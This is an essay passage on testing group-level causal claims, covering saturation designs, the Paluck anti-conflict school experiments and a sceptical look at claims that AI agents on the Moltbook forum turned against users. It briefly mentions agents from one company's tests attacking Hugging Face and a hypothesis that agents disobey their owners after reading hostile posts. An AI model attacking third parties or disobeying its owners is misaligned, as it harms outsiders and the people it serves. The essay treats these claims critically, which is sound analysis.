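Goin's *Norms and Harassment in a Social Network* summarises a study by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck and her colleague Hana Shepherd, who mapped the friendships of 291 students at a Connecticut high school. They then chose some well-connected students at random to speak against harassment at school assemblies. Students with more ties to the speakers came to see harassment as less accepted at the school, and they harassed others less. The study found no change in their personal beliefs about harassment.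 What people think others accept may therefore be a better variable to try first than their private opinions, although the study covered only one school.

For the laboratory, the variable could be the share of a team's engineers who expect a colleague to lose standing for reporting a fault. The effect needs defining too, because "silences" implies that people withhold objections, and a quiet team may have found nothing wrong. A researcher could plant 20 known faults in the team's work. If the engineers report 6 of them openly but mention 15 when asked in private, they have withheld 9.

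The claim then becomes: "On this laboratory's teams, engineers report fewer of the faults they notice when more of their colleagues expect the person who reports a fault to lose standing." If only the manager's attitude matters, the share of colleagues with that expectation is also the wrong variable. The laboratory would also have to rule out that engineers report less because teams with harsh managers have tighter deadlines or because outspoken engineers have left. It could test the claim by choosing teams at random and having their managers publicly thank people who report faults.

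### AI society and its users

The claim "AI society is turning against its users" fails at the first step because it doesn't identify a population. The most likely candidate is Moltbook, a forum that opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Agents there seemed to found a religion and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. But Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, and that people could post under any agent's name. A count of hostile posts would therefore include an unknown mix of posts by agents and by people.

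Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. The software behind Moltbook's agents wakes them at set intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li counts the 15% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

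Timing is only indirect evidence, though. An owner can prompt an agent on a regular schedule, and an agent can post irregularly because it finds little on the forum to respond to. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 37% overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners were behind the hostile posts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) is more cautious than Li, stating that it is difficult to tell from public records how far the agents made their own decisions.

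The sentence doesn't identify an effect either. "Turning against" users could mean insulting them, disobeying them or harming them, and a manifesto is evidence only of insults. "Turning" also implies a change, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in Moltbook changed the agents' posts only modestly and that interacting did not make the agents more alike. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't support the sentence, because those agents came from one company's tests and attacked a third party.

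A critic could claim instead that agents disobey their owners more often after reading hostile posts on Moltbook. An experimenter could test that by choosing at random which agents see such posts. But evidence for this claim wouldn't show that a whole society was turning against anyone.

### Randomising groups and shares

The simplest test of a group-level cause is to assign whole groups at random, as in the community trials that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes. A developer might take 40 isolated groups of AI agents and give 20 of them, chosen at random, a shared message board for each group. If the two sets of groups differ by more than chance would explain, the board caused the difference. The relevant sample size is closer to 40 than to the number of agents, since agents in the same group influence one another.

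This design is limited when the treatment goes to individuals. If a laboratory trains everyone on some teams to report faults and nobody on others, it can't tell whether an engineer speaks up because of her own training or because of her colleagues'.

In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran showed how to separate the two. They studied interference, which occurs when treating one person affects another, as when vaccinating a child protects her classmates from infection. In their design, which statisticians call a saturation design, researchers first assign each group a share of members to treat, and then choose those members at random. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) presents it as a compromise between treating all or none of each group and treating the same share of every group.

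Suppose a laboratory trains 20% of the engineers on some teams and 80% on others. The table gives the percentage of noticed faults that engineers report, with invented numbers:

| Share of the team trained | Trained engineers | Untrained engineers | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |

Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out for vaccines. For the laboratory they are:

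- **Direct:** trained engineers report more than untrained ones on the same kind of team, by 30 points where 20% are trained and 25 points where 80% are.
- **Indirect:** untrained engineers report 20 points more on the heavily trained teams than on the others.
- **Total:** trained engineers on heavily trained teams report 45 points more than untrained engineers on the others.
- **Overall:** heavily trained teams as a whole report 34 points more.

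The indirect effect is the best evidence of a group-level cause because it compares only untrained engineers, who gained 20 points from their colleagues' training. A researcher who looked only at the heavily trained teams would find the direct effect of 25 points and miss this gain.

The calculation assumes that teams don't influence one another. It also usually assumes that only the share of trained colleagues matters, not which colleagues they are. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* made both assumptions about villages in Honduras, where researchers assigned each village a level of treatment and then chose households at random. The third step of the procedure is to check the second assumption, which the laboratory could do by training the senior engineers on some teams and the same number of junior engineers on others.

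Even when an indirect effect is clear, part of how it happens remains unknown. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) notes that its method doesn't separate the effect of colleagues' treatment from the effect of what those colleagues then do. For example, an untrained engineer may speak up because her trained colleagues do, or because they told her what they learned in training.

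*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that researchers don't need two stages of randomization, because tossing a coin for each person leads to more people being treated in some groups than in others. This works well for small groups. In groups of four, one group in eight will have all or none of its members treated. But in groups of 100, fewer than one in 25 will have a treated share below 40% or above 60%, so a researcher who wants to compare 20% with 80% has to set those shares deliberately.

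### Replacing the members

A researcher can replace a group's members while keeping its roles, rules and records. If the behaviour continues, it doesn't depend on the original members.

The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did something similar in 1961. They asked small groups in a dark room to say how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to drift in the dark. At first some members were secretly helping the experimenters and gave greatly exaggerated answers. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced one member at a time. The norm of exaggerating outlasted the people who started it. Newcomers kept it up for several rounds after the last helper had gone, although their estimates gradually fell back towards those of people judging alone.

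With AI agents, the experimenter can test whether a behaviour follows the role by using the same model swap that tests for shared weights, replacing an agent's model while keeping its prompt and messages. In other groups, the experimenter can give the same agent a new role. If the behaviour follows the role, an operator who shuts down a troublesome agent should expect its replacement in that role to cause the same trouble.

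### Norms in 56 schools

Paluck, Shepherd and Peter Aronow randomised both groups and members in *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), a study of bullying and other conflict in New Jersey middle schools. The notes to their data, published under the same title (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020), describe the design. The researchers chose 60 of the more than 110 schools that responded to an invitation, and four dropped out before randomisation. The 24,191 students in the remaining 56 schools each named up to ten schoolmates they spent time with. The researchers sorted the schools into sets of four similar schools and drew 28 schools at random to receive the programme.

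In each of these schools, an algorithm picked a group of up to 64 students, and the researchers invited a random half of them to take part, about 26 per school. The participants met every two weeks with programme staff to discuss conflicts at their school and how to respond. They also made posters and gave orange wristbands to students they saw being friendly or calming a conflict. At the end of the year, the researchers surveyed students about what behaviour their school accepted, and collected disciplinary records from 49 of the schools.

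The original article reported 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict in the schools with the programme. In a *Correction* (2018), Paluck and colleagues lowered this to 25%. They had divided an effect adjusted for background differences by an unadjusted average for the other schools, and adjusting both gives the lower figure. They also stated that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A 25% fall would matter to a school, but the experiment can't rule out chance as the cause.

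The effect was larger where the participants included more "social referents", meaning students in the top tenth of their school by how many others named them. So a school can't predict the programme's effect from the number of participants alone, and the number of social referents among them is a better predictor.

Aronow and Samii used the same experiment to ask how the influence spread. They looked at 2,050 eligible students and whether each reported wearing a wristband, compared with eligible students in schools without the programme:

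| Situation in a programme school | Increase in wristband wearing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the student nor any friend took part | 6 points | −7 to 18 |
| A friend took part, but not the student | 15 points | 10 to 21 |
| The student and a friend took part | 30 points | 26 to 34 |

The influence seems to have passed through friends more than through a general atmosphere in the school. But the wristbands came from the programme, and almost nobody in the other schools wore one, so a participant's friend may simply have had a better chance of getting one.

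The evidence that friends reduced actual conflict is weaker. In *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions*, Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta (2023) found that taking part made students 7 percentage points more likely to talk about conflict and 14 percentage points more likely to wear a wristband. They found no detectable effect on the number of conflicts among participants or students whose closest eligible friend took part. Their comparison would miss an improvement that reached everyone in a school equally, so it doesn't refute the 25% estimate. But it also doesn't support the idea that conflict fell because participants influenced their friends.

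Other analyses differ on the size of the influence on friends. *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (2019) estimated a small effect in the five largest programme schools, while *Rerandomization and high-dimensional adjustment with assignment-dependent auxiliary variables under network interference* (2026) found a statistically significant one among 196 students. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that such estimates are fragile because they depend on how accurately students named their friends and how far the researcher assumes influence spreads. If the programme also affects friends of friends, a researcher who counts those students as unaffected will get a biased estimate.

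The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that students take up a visible sign of a norm from their friends than that a changed norm reduces conflict. It was also limited to volunteer schools in one state over one year, and a new state law already required all of them to run anti-bullying programmes. A trial of an English and Welsh version may provide more evidence about conflict. It began in September 2023, and the trial registry ISRCTN gives January 2027 as its completion date. In the earlier pilot, schools' behaviour records varied so much that the measure of disciplinary incidents needed more work, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Grassroots*.

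### When nobody can randomise

One objection is that researchers can rarely randomise institutions. They cannot, for example, assign half the world's AI companies to a less competitive market. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that two-stage trials are rare in practice even for vaccines.

Two-stage experiments are less rare elsewhere. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls them increasingly common and reports convincing evidence that a large attendance programme affected people it hadn't treated. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites experiments on labour-market policy, observers in Ghana, school choice in India and business training in Kenyan markets. Researchers can often randomise part of an institution, such as its teams or branches, when they can't randomise the whole.

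Where they can't do even that, an accident may replace an experiment, as the Moltbook shutdown did, or minutes and messages may show what a decision-maker knew at the time. The early steps of the procedure don't require an experiment, and the claim about AI society failed before anyone had to test it.

The objection is strongest for changes that have never happened. AI has not replaced most workers in any country, so the predictions of *Gradual Disempowerment* can't yet be checked against a real case, and by the time they can, it could be too late to act. People who make such predictions can still test each step separately, for example against the history of oil-rich states, but they should be less confident in the whole prediction than in any one step.

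### When shorthand is enough

Another objection is that such a strict procedure would rule out useful shorthand. Going through seven steps before saying that the market fell would be tiresome, and loose terms help people begin an inquiry. Paluck and colleagues put "climates of conflict" in their title, and a rule against vague collective nouns might have stopped them from asking the question at all. But they could say what they meant by the phrase, which was what students thought their school accepted and how many conflicts the school recorded.

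Speakers can therefore keep using the shorthand if they could expand it when asked. The full procedure is worth following when somebody is about to spend money, change a rule or punish someone because of the claim. Li reports that a cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the premise that Moltbook's agents had become sentient. Anyone thinking of buying it had good reason to ask who was writing the posts.
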